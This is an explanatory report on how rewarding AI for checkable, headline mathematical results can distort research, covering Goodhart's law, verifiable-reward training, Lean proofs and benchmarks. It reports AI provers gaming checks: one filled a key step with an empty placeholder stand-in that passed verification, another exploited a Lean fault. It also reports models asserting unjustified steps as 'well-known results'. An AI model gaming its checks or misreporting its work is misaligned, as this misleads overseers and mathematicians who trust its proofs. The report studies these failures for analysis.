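# How rewarding AI for headline mathematical results can distort research

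## Goodhart's law and what mathematical research is for

Mathematicians establish facts by proof, a step-by-step argument from accepted starting points. In 2025 and 2026 AI systems began to write proofs too, including some for problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for generations. The companies that build these systems use mathematical problems to train and advertise them.

Problems suit both purposes because success is easy to recognise. A proof either works or doesn't, and a newspaper can report the solution of a famous problem in one sentence. A headline result is one that is easy to state, check and publicise in this way. Many mathematicians object that solving problems was never the whole aim. Solutions mattered largely because finding them tended to leave people understanding something new. The number of solutions could therefore serve as a proxy, a measurable stand-in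 for understanding, which is hard to measure. The worry is that companies, and researchers along with them, will now pursue the proxy for its own sake, and that solutions will no longer tend to bring understanding.

### Goodhart, Strathern and Campbell

The general form of this worry comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks wanted to control inflation but could not do so directly, so they adopted intermediate targets for the growth of some measure of the money in the economy. Each country tended to pick the measure that had so far moved most steadily with national income, and hence with inflation. *The demand for money in the United Kingdom* (Hacche) describes how Bank of England economists had for some time estimated equations for how much money people and firms choose to hold. The British authorities changed their approach in 1971. Charles Goodhart (1984), in *Problems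 of Monetary Management*, called the experience of running the new system "troublesome and at times unhappy".

By 1975 many of the old relationships had broken down, partly because of the oil shock and wild interest rates of 1973 and 1974. Goodhart recalls in the encyclopedia entry *Goodhart's law* (2018) that the worst breakdowns seemed to come in the measures that governments had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, he proposed as a law that a statistical pattern tends to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He meant the line as a joke, and he writes that it rested on limited observation and no deeper analysis, though people cite it as if it were a theorem.

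The best-known wording of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an article on the spread of audit through British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." According to the entry *Goodhart's Law* in FORRT's glossary for open research, Strathern was writing about examination performance.

The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a parallel law in the 1970s through work on evaluating social programmes. He argued that the more weight a number carries in public decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it, and the more likely it is to distort the activity it should be tracking. The point about distortion goes further than Goodhart did. When a central bank's money target fails, the bank loses a signal, but in Campbell's police example the target also distorted police work itself. Where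 superiors judged police forces by the share of crimes they solved, a burglar could get a lighter sentence by confessing to extra unsolved burglaries, some of which he had probably not committed.

Proxies often work, sometimes for a long time, but can then fail abruptly, for a mathematical reason. The proxy and the goal, treated as functions, may agree closely over the ordinary range and still have their maxima in quite different places. Optimizing the proxy mildly then advances the goal too, but optimizing it hard may not. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several ways in which a metric that once improved a system can become useless or harmful.

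*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives a formal version of Goodhart's law for an idealised AI agent. Unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises it does worse than an agent acting with no information about the goal. If the agent's capabilities are limited enough, some proxy with a modest amount of information does help. The theorem concerns an abstract agent, which is very different from a mathematics department, but it gives a reason not to rely much on a proxy's past success once something far more capable starts optimising it.

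A measure can also rise at the goal's expense without anybody cheating. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991), an economics paper on incentive pay, discusses the dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would stop encouraging curiosity and practising spoken and written expression, and would drill the basic skills on the test instead. The students would really learn those skills, and the scores would be accurate. This is effort diversion, in which people move effort from valuable work that isn't rewarded to work that is. A footnote in the paper gives an example of gaming, which means raising the measure by means that do nothing for the goal. In 1989 a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, gave her geography classes answers to the statewide test to improve her own rating. An auditor may catch gaming, but diversion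 leaves accurate numbers, so finding it requires noticing what people have stopped doing.

### Open problems and proofs that a computer checks

An open problem is a precise statement that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Some are minor puzzles, but others shape whole fields, such as the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 statement about the distribution of the prime numbers that stayed open until November 2026. False solutions are common. Terence Tao (2026) remarks in *Mathematics in the Age of AI* that every mathematician with a public email address is familiar with the steady stream of supposed proofs of that hypothesis. Traditionally, the only defence was for experts to read the argument and look for the error.

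Another defence is a formal proof, which is written in a language that lets a computer check every step. The most important such language here is Lean, a project begun in 2013. Its creator, de Moura (2025), describes it as both a programming language and a proof assistant. Take the claim that the square of an odd number is odd. The user first defines a number n as odd if n = 2k + 1 for some whole number k. To prove the claim, the user must supply a whole number m for which n² = 2m + 1. If the user offers m = 2k² + 2k, Lean confirms the algebra. If the user offers m = 2k² + k, Lean rejects the proof. Longer proofs consist of many such steps and draw on Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems. A program called the kernel does the final checking, so a reader has to trust the kernel but can ignore the reputation of the person or AI that wrote the proof.

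The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came in this form. On November 20, 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic who worked with its model Claude, released 17 million lines of Lean. The next day a joint statement, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified the proof as correct on four grounds:

- The formal statement in Mathlib really is the Riemann hypothesis.
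- The code compiles.
- The theorem that the code proves is exactly that statement.
- Several proof checkers, including ones that third parties wrote in other programming languages, accept the proof.

Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 modules compiled without error, the main theorems relied on only three standard axioms, and one independent checker went through the full proof in under 28 minutes.

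Machines can do nearly all of this. People have to do the first item, since a flawless proof of a subtly wrong statement would pass every mechanical test, and experts in number theory had vetted Mathlib's version of the statement beforehand. Once the statement is sound, the result is very hard to game. But formal proof doesn't prevent diversion and may even encourage it, because it makes one part of a mathematician's work perfectly checkable while the rest stays as hard to measure as before. A Lean certificate shows that a theorem is true but not why, and reading 17 million lines at one line a second would take about 197 days without a break.

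### Thurston on what mathematicians accomplish

The best-known argument that mathematical research is for understanding why results are true is William Thurston's 1994 essay *On proof and progress in mathematics*. Thurston wrote that mathematicians succeed when their work helps other people think more clearly and effectively about mathematics. He rejected the picture of mathematicians as people who start from axioms and turn out theorems, and said they have no "abstract production quota" to meet.

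Thurston pointed to the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken's proof used a massive computer calculation and caused controversy. Thurston thought hardly anyone doubted the result, but people wanted a proof they could understand. He compared this to a beginner printing out the first 10,000 primes and finding that a list of answers was not what he wanted.

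Thurston thought formalising mathematics was very worthwhile and expected programs for it to become part of the ordinary working environment before long, but at the time he called formal proofs "out of reach and mostly irrelevant". They are now within reach. Whether they are relevant depends on what one wants from a proof, and Thurston thought the proofs that matter most are the ones people can follow.

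Thurston believed mathematics was held back because hiring, promotion and prizes depended on credit for proving theorems, which he called "theorem-credits". He cited two episodes from his own career. In the first, as a young man, he proved a run of striking theorems about foliations, which are ways of slicing a space into layers. Within a couple of years, people were leaving the subject. Colleagues told him, as a compliment, that he was killing the field, and advised others to keep out of it. He believed interesting questions remained. He thought people left because his papers assumed too much background for newcomers to learn from them, and because other mathematicians needed theorem-credits too.

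Later, working on three-dimensional spaces, he took a different approach. He sent course notes to a mailing list that grew to about 1,200 people, spent his time on the background ideas, and was slow to publish proofs he already knew. Others found their own proofs, some of which led to new mathematics, and the subject flourished.

The account in Thurston's essay is the closest thing in the older literature to what mathematicians now fear from AI, a source of correct theorems so productive that other mathematicians leave the field. But it is Thurston's memory of two cases, with only his own impressions for comparison, and he had something at stake. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) recalls that he was defending his work on three-dimensional spaces, which Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had used as an example when they criticised speculative mathematics the year before the essay. People who quote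 the essay often forget this context. By that paper's account, Thurston never fully published the proof, but by his own, published sources by himself and others had by then documented the theorem.

In *Response to comments on “Theoretical mathematics”*, Jaffe and Quinn granted that Thurston had identified real weaknesses in how mathematicians teach and communicate. But they thought he had steered the discussion away from "truth in advertising" and from the written record, which lets mathematicians rely on work they have not checked themselves. The point is fair, and Thurston partly concedes it when he notes that people sometimes want a validated result only so that they can quote it. Lean now provides much of the reliability Jaffe and Quinn wanted, but it does almost nothing for the teaching and communication that concerned Thurston.

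### Goals that used to rise together

Tao's essay, which grew out of a lecture to the International Congress of Mathematicians in July 2026, starts from the question of what the profession is trying to do. His list, which he calls partial, has seven goals:

- solving open problems, pure and applied
- developing theories and techniques
- understanding the world
- sustaining a community of mathematicians
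- training the next generation and letting it steer the subject
- adding to a shared body of knowledge
- making things of lasting beauty

Tao argues that in the past, progress on one of these goals usually brought progress on the others. Somebody solves a hard problem with a new technique, a group forms around the technique, students learn it, it enters textbooks, and someone finds an unexpected application. Mathematicians could therefore aim at one or two of the goals and leave the rest unstated. Tao offers this as a historical judgement, without data. Thurston's work on foliations suggests that the link could fail well before AI arrived.

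Tao gives two reasons why AI is especially likely to break it. The first is technical. In his account, generative AI optimises for output that appears satisfactory, which makes it unusually good at finding gaps between a measure and what it is meant to measure. The second is economic. The AI industry is rewarded for achievements it can demonstrate, quote and score, and mathematicians had been using those same achievements as proxies. Formal checking reduces the technical problem for correctness, but not for clarity or insight, which a proof checker can't verify. It also doesn't change the economic incentives.

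He then considers problem-solving alone and revises the goal to fix each flaw he finds. "Solve as many problems as possible" leads to a flood of wrong solutions, so the goal must include verification. It must also include clear exposition, because a verified proof may be one that nobody understands, not even the people who prompted the model. Readable proofs accomplish little until other mathematicians accept them and use them in their own work. Results that last eventually enter the textbooks, restated in their natural generality and with what Tao calls the right proof in place of the first one. This gives five stages, of which he writes that only the first was ever an explicit goal: proof generation, verification, exposition, digestion and acceptance by the community, and incorporation into the definitive theory.

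Digestion is the work mathematicians do to read, simplify, explain and reuse a new proof until it becomes part of their shared theory. Good writing helps, but authors and their tools cannot do this work alone, because other mathematicians have to understand the proof for themselves. Polish can even hinder digestion. Tao reproduces a page of a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain that he covered in frustrated notes when young, and says he came to understand how Bourgain thought by struggling through such papers. A text in which every step looks equally easy also lacks the warnings that human proofs contain before a hard part, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma.

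Tao considers the last stage, digestion, the slowest, the most valuable and the least open to AI. AI developers also have a reason to care about it, because their models train on the settled theories it produces. Tao thinks the profession should give less credit for being first and more for digestion.

### Three rewards for one result

Discussions of "incentives" in AI mathematics often conflate rewards that go to different parties. One is the checkable reward, which goes to the model during training. The model produces answers or proofs, an automatic test accepts or rejects them, and the training procedure makes the model more likely to produce accepted ones. With a good test, this can reward correctness. Human understanding is harder to reward this way, because the test would have to detect whether a reader had learned something. The typical risk is gaming, in which the test accepts some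 wrong answers or proofs and training may make the model more likely to produce them.

The company's reward is publicity, which brings customers and investors. This favours problems with famous names, because outsiders recognise the achievement, and it pulls effort away from exposition even if nobody cheats. It also affects what the public hears. Tao complains of severe reporting bias in the evidence about AI's mathematical ability, since developers announce successes and pass over failures, and often leave out the number of attempts, the computing cost and the amount of human help. Goodhart noticed that governments that have set a target often want to show that they have met it, and may overlook manipulation that lets them claim success. A company that picks its own mathematical target and then announces the result is in much the same position.

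Mathematicians' careers depended on proofs before AI models could write them. Quanta Magazine's *Mathematical Beauty, Truth and Proof in the Age of AI* (2025) says that the profession measures people by the kinds of theorems they can prove, and by how many. Priority strengthens the incentive to prove theorems, because whoever proves a result first gets the credit, and there is little for coming second with a better explanation.

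Solving a famous open problem rewards all three parties at once, which probably explains much of the attention such problems now get. But each party's incentives need a separate remedy. For example, a hiring committee that starts to count survey articles does not change a model's training signal, and training a model to write better expositions does not change what newspapers choose to print.

### How a faster tool can move effort the wrong way

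Holmstrom and Milgrom wanted to explain why so many employers pay a fixed wage even when they have good measures of output. In their model, an employee divides attention among several tasks, and the employer sees only imperfect signals of how each is going. Pay is a fixed sum β plus a bonus on each signal, w = α₁x₁ + … + αₙxₙ + β, where the x's are the signals and the α's are the bonus rates. How burdensome the employee finds the work depends on the total attention given to all tasks, so a bigger bonus on one task draws attention away from the others.

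So the harder a task is to measure, the weaker the bonuses should be for every task that competes with it for attention, and sometimes it is best to offer no bonus. Another remedy is to split the job, giving one worker the easily measured tasks, with strong incentives, and someone else the rest. Proof and explanation fit this pattern well, because colleagues can count theorems much more easily than they can measure understanding.

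In that model the employer shifts attention by changing the pay. AI can shift it without a change in pay, by changing how much an hour of work produces. The following illustration is original to this report, and its formulas are not based on data. A researcher has one unit of effort and spends x of it on proofs and the rest on explanation. Proof output is S = k√x, where k measures how productive proof work is, and explanation output is E = √(1 − x), so both kinds of work have diminishing returns. The profession rewards S + E, giving both equal weight.

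The researcher shifts effort until a little more would earn the same in either kind of work. This happens when k/(2√x) = 1/(2√(1 − x)), which gives x = k²/(1 + k²). Without AI, k = 1 and the researcher splits the effort evenly. If AI triples the productivity of proof work, so that k = 3, the researcher puts nine tenths of the effort into proofs.

The effect on mathematics depends on how proofs and explanations combine to create value. Value could be S times E or the smaller of S and E, and the table shows both cases.

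| Case | x | S | E | S × E | Smaller of S and E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1, researcher follows the reward | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| k = 3, researcher follows the reward | 0.9 | 2.85 | 0.32 | 0.90 | 0.32 |
| k = 3, effort split evenly | 0.5 | 2.12 | 0.71 | 1.50 | 0.71 |
| k = 3, most effort on explanation | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

If value is S + E, the reward matches the goal, and AI raises the total from 1.41 to 3.16. If value is the product, the researcher who follows the reward still produces more than before, 0.9 against 0.5, but an even split would have produced 1.5. This gap widens as AI improves, because the reward-follower's product never exceeds 1, however large k is, while the even split yields k/2. If value is the smaller of S and E, following the reward lowers it from 0.71 to 0.32. The researcher could have reached 0.95 by letting AI speed up the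 proofs and spending the time saved on explaining them.

In the example, x changes even though nobody cheats and the profession never lowers its reward for explanation. Tripling the productivity of proof work has the same effect on x as tripling the reward for proofs. The profession would have to triple its reward for explanation to bring the researcher back to an even split. If AI instead triples the productivity of both kinds of work, x stays at 0.5 and both outputs triple.

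So the harm depends on how much a result needs explanation to be valuable, and on whether AI can also explain the results it proves. The need for explanation surely varies. An engineer who needs to know that a method is safe can use a certified theorem without an explanation, which is close to the case of the simple sum. Thurston's work on foliations was closer to the smaller-of-the-two case, because he had proved theorems that few people could use.

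Tao finds the quality of AI-written proofs mixed so far. Their grammar is nearly perfect, but they often spend too long on trivial points, rush through the new idea and leave out how the result relates to earlier work. He expects the writing to improve considerably if AI's research abilities grow as he assumes. But even a model that wrote superbly would speed up only the writing, and readers would still need time to digest the results.

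## Training and testing AI models on answers that can be checked

Training a model to do mathematics takes far more attempts than people could read and grade, so AI companies favour problems where a program can check the result. Training on such problems is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) describes it as the dominant way to improve a model's mathematical reasoning after its initial training on text.

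### The training loop

For problems with a known answer, the loop works like this:

1. The model writes several attempts at a problem, each ending in a final answer.
2. A program extracts each final answer and compares it with the known one.
3. An attempt with a matching answer earns a reward of 1, and any other attempt earns 0.
4. The training procedure adjusts the model so that it becomes more likely to write text like the rewarded attempts and less likely to write text like the others.

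*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes methods that score each attempt relative to the others on the same problem. In a simplified version, a right attempt earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. If two of eight attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25, so each right attempt counts as +0.75 and each wrong one as −0.25. If all eight are right or all are wrong, every attempt counts as zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Developers therefore need harder problems as their models improve.

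A checker has to recognise that 1/2, 0.5 and 2/4 are the same number. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) lists text rules, numerical tolerances and symbolic algebra as ways to do this. *Where the Verifier Fails* reports an audit in which a checker using symbolic algebra gave no verdict on 12.7% of inputs but was right about all the others. A checker that compared tidied-up text judged every input but wrongly rejected 4.8%, and each wrong rejection penalises the model for a right answer.

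A proof checker such as Lean can replace the answer key. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes how Google DeepMind's AlphaProof works. The model first learned to imitate single steps from human-written proofs in libraries such as Mathlib. To prove something new, it searches a tree in which each node represents what remains to be shown and each branch is a Lean command that changes it. If a command splits the goal into several parts, the system must prove all of them, and it starts with the one it rates as hardest. Its developers used automatic translation into Lean to build a large supply of training problems.

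### What the reward leaves out

A final-answer reward depends only on the last line of an attempt, so a model that reaches the right number through a false step gets the same reward as one that reasons correctly. *Checking the Checkers* counts this as a false positive if the designer's aim is valid reasoning, and notes that a model can learn to exploit a checker's systematic errors but not its random ones.

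*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied false positives in programming, where a model earns a reward if its code passes a set of tests. Stricter tests rejected 2,821 of the rewarded programs, and about 48% of these were actually wrong (uncertainty range 36% to 61%). The others included adequate programs rejected by a faulty stricter test. The study also concluded that the model had not learned to exploit the weak tests, so imperfect rewards do not always lead to gaming.

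Lean closes this gap for reasoning by checking every step of a proof. But a proof earns the same reward whether it is clear or tangled, and whether or not it credits the earlier work it repeats. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) use the term "subconscious plagiarism" for the risk that a model reproduces an argument from its training data without acknowledging it, and they point out that formal verification does not prevent this.

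The reward also doesn't measure whether a problem was worth solving. Developers choose the problems, and they have reason to prefer ones that suit the checker. *OEIS Open* (2026) started with 2,649 open conjectures about sequences of whole numbers and used a model to pick 500 that were interesting but also "good candidates for automated theorem-proving". Such conjectures are relatively easy to state correctly in Lean because they mostly involve whole numbers and elementary operations.

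Gangloff (2026), in *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity*, sees a similar pattern in AI discoveries. The best-known results of two Google DeepMind search systems, FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, were nearly all constructions that a computer can check directly, such as a better arrangement of spheres or a faster way to multiply matrices. Gangloff contrasts them with Galois's explanation of which polynomial equations have solutions in radicals, which required a new kind of object, the group, and could not have come from accumulating examples. AI results are no longer confined to constructions, however. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which announces the model of that name, reports that the model helped to prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie at most 186 apart, improving on the previous best bound of 240.

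### Right answers with wrong proofs

*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) examines how often AI models reach a right answer through a bad argument. It collects 5,062 proofs that six models wrote for 1,010 competition problems. The 13 judges who graded them had all competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, or reached the last stages of selection for it. About a tenth of the proofs went to two judges, who agreed on 90.4% of them, which implies that a single judge errs about 5% of the time.

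For 112 of the problems, the team checked whether attempts with a correct final answer also had a correct proof. The problems came from *MathArena* (2025), a benchmark that uses a program to grade final answers and two human judges to grade proofs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 had similar final-answer scores, but when the judges also required a valid proof, Gemini lost 8% of its score and o3 lost almost 30%. The final-answer scores therefore missed a large difference in how well the two models reasoned.

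*IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025) compared final answers with proofs in research mathematics. Mathematicians wrote 77 problems, many with follow-up questions that a program could grade. The models could search the web and use mathematical software. Each problem's author graded the main proof from 0 to 3 without knowing which model had written it. In the 2026 version, GPT-5.4 did best on both measures, with 75% on the final answers and complete proofs for 49% of the problems. The two percentages cover different sets of questions, so the difference between them is not a reliable measure of the gap between answering and proving. On the 45 questions with both kinds of grade, the correlation between them was 0.51, so final answers were only a moderate guide to the quality of the proofs.

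The errors were also hard to spot. Schmitt and colleagues found that a model would often add a single unjustified assumption that made the problem much easier, and confidently present it as a "well-known result". Different models sometimes made the same false step independently, which could look like agreement. Dekoninck and colleagues found that only 114 of more than 1,700 incorrect solutions acknowledged that the model had failed to solve the problem, and o3 wrote all but five of those 114.

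These results show a gap between getting final answers right and writing sound proofs, but they don't show that training on final answers caused the gap. To test that, someone would have to train two otherwise identical models, rewarding one for answers and the other for proofs. Developers have since replaced the models in both studies. Gemini's small loss also suggests that a large gap is not inevitable.

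One possible remedy is to reward the proof itself, using another model as the judge. Dekoninck and colleagues found that GPT-5, taking a majority vote over five readings, judged proofs correctly 90.8% of the time, about as often as human judges agreed with each other. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports an automatic grader whose average marks for 14 models correlated with expert marks at 0.96 on basic problems and 0.93 on advanced ones. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) used a grader to choose the best of 16 proofs. The chosen proofs averaged 4.14 points out of 7, compared with 2.48 when a pass-or-fail grader chose and 4.62 when the proof with the highest expert mark was chosen.

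A grader like this could reward sound reasoning, and perhaps clarity. But using one means giving up the fixed answer key, and the grader's mistakes may be systematic. Three of the four models that Dekoninck and colleagues compared were worse at judging their own proofs than other models' proofs, which is a bad sign for any training scheme in which a model grades itself.

### Proving the wrong statement

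A formal proof removes doubts about the reasoning, but the statement it proves may not match what the mathematician meant. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a collection of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, 1,642 of them open conjectures, which Google DeepMind maintains with outside contributors. The contributors have so far corrected 291 statements that did not match the intended meaning. Some errors came from the translation into Lean, and others from a source that was wrong or left out a condition every expert would have taken for granted. AI provers regularly try to prove or disprove everything in the collection, and the maintainers find that the results mainly expose faulty statements, so a sudden proof of an open conjecture there is more likely to be due to an error in the statement than to a mathematical discovery.

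Older tests have the same flaws. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) examined a popular set of school-level competition problems and found 16 statements that were impossible to prove as written. Other statements were much simpler than the original problems, so a model earned full credit for an easier task.

Feng and colleagues ran into the problem on a large scale without Lean. They gave a research system built on Gemini the 700 problems that a website of Paul Erdős's questions then listed as open. After an AI checker had filtered the answers, human mathematicians graded 200 of them:

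| Grade | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Technically correct, but not an answer to the intended problem | 50 | 25% |
| Correct and an answer to the intended problem | 13 | 6.5% |

So about four in five of the technically correct answers didn't address the intended problem. Many of the misreadings arose because nobody had told the model which definitions the website used. Others came from errors on the website or in Erdős's own papers. The model wasn't obviously cheating, but all 63 answers would have earned the same reward for technical correctness.

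Other cases look more like gaming. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes an attempt to formalise OpenAI's disproof of an Erdős conjecture about distances between points. The disproof relies on number theory that Mathlib mostly lacks. The rules barred the system from assuming the missing results, so it made up an empty stand-in for the objects involved and filled in the key step with placeholder values. The automatic checks accepted this, although it proved nothing about the real objects. The system then got stuck because later steps needed properties the stand-in lacked.

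*Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) mentions a report that a version of DeepSeek-Prover had exploited a fault in the Lean software itself.

Better software can block many of these tricks. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses a checker called Comparator, which holds its own trusted copy of the statement to be proved. Comparator rejects a submission that changes the statement, redefines a term in it or adds an axiom, and it rechecks the whole proof with Lean's kernel. These checks don't help if the trusted copy is wrong. *AI4SLT* (2026), a project to formalise part of statistics, reports three faulty statements that passed several rounds of AI checking. The system kept trying to prove them until a person found counterexamples.

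### When more optimisation helps and when it hurts

A proxy can differ from the goal and still be worth pursuing. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) showed that the outcome of pursuing it depends on how often the gap between proxy and goal is extremely large. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) extended the result to cases where the gap depends on the goal.

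Write the score as M = G + ξ, where G is the true value of a piece of work and ξ is the error in the score. To represent optimisation, keep only work that scores above some threshold m, then raise m without limit. Majka and El-Mhamdi distinguish four outcomes:

| Outcome | What happens as the threshold rises |
|---|---|
| No Goodhart effect | The score stays informative, and the true value approaches its maximum |
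| Benign | The score stops being informative, but the true value still approaches its maximum |
| Weak | The average true value stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | The true value falls to its minimum |

The benign case is when both G and ξ follow the bell curve, whose thin tails make extreme values very rare. Suppose they are independent, with a variance of 4 for G and 1 for ξ. Across all work, the correlation between score and true value is 0.89. Among work scoring above 20, the average true value is about 16, since true value makes up four fifths of a high score on average. But the correlation within this group is only about 0.2, because the pieces all have similar scores and differ mostly through luck. Choosing by score has still worked very well, even though the score is now a poor guide to which of the top pieces is best.

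If the error has a heavy tail, so that enormous errors occur now and then, while enormous true values remain very rare, the highest scores come mostly from large errors. When error and value are independent, this gives the weak case, in which pushing the score up eventually stops improving the work. Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct an example of the strong case, where large errors tend to occur on work of little value. In that example, the average true value shrinks in proportion to 1/m^(b−1), where m is the score threshold and b describes the tail of the error. With b = 3, doubling the threshold cuts the average true value to a quarter.

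A loophole in a formal statement loosely resembles a heavy-tailed error, since an empty proof can earn the full reward for a famous problem. But a pass-or-fail reward has only two values, while the theorems concern scores that can grow without limit, and the actual tails for mathematical rewards are unknown. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can locate in advance the point where optimisation becomes harmful, and concludes that general-purpose AI needs a limit on optimisation. The uncertainty is real, but that conclusion assumes that the strong case is the normal one. For the correctness of formal proofs, at least, people can keep finding and closing the loopholes.

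### What checkable rewards have achieved

Without reliable checks, mathematicians would have to sort through many false proofs. In the Gemini project, 137 of the 200 answers were flawed even after an AI checker had filtered them. Lean would have rejected any such argument at the faulty step. However, Feng and colleagues note that only a tiny part of the mathematical literature is available in Lean, which leaves a model with fewer known results to build on.

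AI has also made discoveries that mathematicians consider important. In 1946 Erdős conjectured a limit on how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. On May 20, 2026, OpenAI announced that a general-purpose reasoning model had disproved the conjecture. According to *Automation Without Understanding* (2026), the model drew on algebraic number theory, which developed around quite different questions. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, wrote that he would have recommended the result without hesitation to the *Annals of Mathematics*, the field's most prestigious journal. If OpenAI trained the model in the usual way, the skill it gained on problems with known answers carried over to an unsolved one.

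Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website, has criticised its use as a benchmark. But in his paper with Adamczewski, he calls the AI solutions of this problem and two other famous ones "a watershed moment".

Formal statements are also useful for checking results found with AI. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known conjecture about when polynomial maps have polynomial inverses, and said he had found it with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. *Formal Conjectures* already contained a Lean version of the conjecture, so a formal proof could confirm the counterexample against a statement that had not been written to fit it.

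The unit-distance disproof, by contrast, needed people to check and explain it. Nine mathematicians checked it and, on the day of the announcement, published a companion paper that rewrote the argument so that others could follow it. No checkable reward had required the model to provide that explanation.

### From school problems to open problems

A benchmark stops being useful when the best models all score close to 100%. *Formal Conjectures* reports that provers now routinely solve more than 99% of miniF2F, the school-level set with the faulty statements. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 IMO and scored 35 out of 42, enough for a gold medal. Former medallists graded its answers. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think achieved the same score with official certification.

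AI systems soon did well on university competition problems too. In the 2025 experiment by Dekoninck and colleagues, the best formal prover they compared solved under 19% of problems from the Putnam, a competition for undergraduates. By April 2026, two systems had each solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam in Lean, according to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026).

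FrontierMath was supposed to stay difficult for longer. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes it as several hundred unpublished problems, with research-level mathematics in Tier 4. The early Tier 4 scores below come from Epoch AI's posts *FrontierMath Tier 4* and *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. The later scores come from The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* and OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra.

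| Model | Tier 4 score | Version of the test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | 13% | original |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 31% | original |
| GPT-5.5 | about 75% | revised |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88% | revised |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | revised |

The two versions are not strictly comparable. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* says that the June 2026 revision dealt with errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems. Experts had written and vetted those problems, so even a test with definite answers can contain many mistakes.

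OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the original 48 Tier 4 problems and their solutions, which raised the suspicion that its models had an unfair advantage. In Epoch AI's results, however, GPT-5.2 Pro did better on the problems OpenAI could not see. It solved 10 of those 20, compared with 5 of the 28 that OpenAI could see.

Companies still decide, through their announcements, which scores the public notices. OpenAI's introduction to GPT-6 Astra opens with the model's near-perfect FrontierMath result. A table much further down shows that it scored 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge in many subjects, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%. A reader who stopped after the first paragraphs would miss this weaker result. OpenAI also notes that its scores are the highest across different levels of effort.

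Benchmark designers have turned to open problems because the other tests are nearly used up. Solving an open problem can now make headlines, which increases the temptation to report only the successes. Adamczewski and Bloom take up Tao's complaint about this reporting bias and call announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator". Their benchmark fixes its list of problems in advance. Bloom chose 68 open Erdős problems that would each deserve a paper in a high-level journal if a human solved them. Five models each tried every problem once. They could spend up to $300 and work for up to 72 hours on a problem, and had to answer with a Lean proof.

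GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of the Erdős problems and the other four models solved none. Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4, but Tier 4 requires final answers to problems that somebody has already solved, while the Erdős test requires complete proofs for unsolved problems. Those proofs must also be written in a language that may lack the necessary background theory, so Adamczewski and Bloom warn that their scores may substantially understate the models' mathematical ability.

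## The Erdős problems as an informal benchmark

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, wrote more than 1,500 papers and posed thousands of questions, mostly about whole numbers, networks and ways of arranging things. He scattered the questions through papers and letters, and offered cash prizes for some. For years nobody kept a full record, so a mathematician working on one often couldn't tell whether somebody had already answered it.

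Thomas Bloom began collecting the Erdős problems on erdosproblems.com in early 2023. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, he made the site for his own use and half expected that nobody else would visit. He hoped that modern techniques would settle the obscure problems and leave "a core of interesting, difficult problems" at the limits of what mathematicians know. Even a trivial solution helps with that by removing an unimportant problem from the list, but counting it as a point in a contest is misleading.

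### From a personal list to a scoreboard

Bloom started with a couple of hundred problems and kept adding more. Between January 2024 and August 2025, 111 problems changed status from open to solved, which is five or six a month. Some changed only because someone had found or checked an old proof. The later totals come from *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Feng and colleagues, and Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

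| Date | Problems listed | Solved | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 31, 2025 | 1,105 | about 420 | 685 |
| around January 2026 | 1,179 | 483 | about 696 |
| August 2026 | 1,217 | 565 | 652 |

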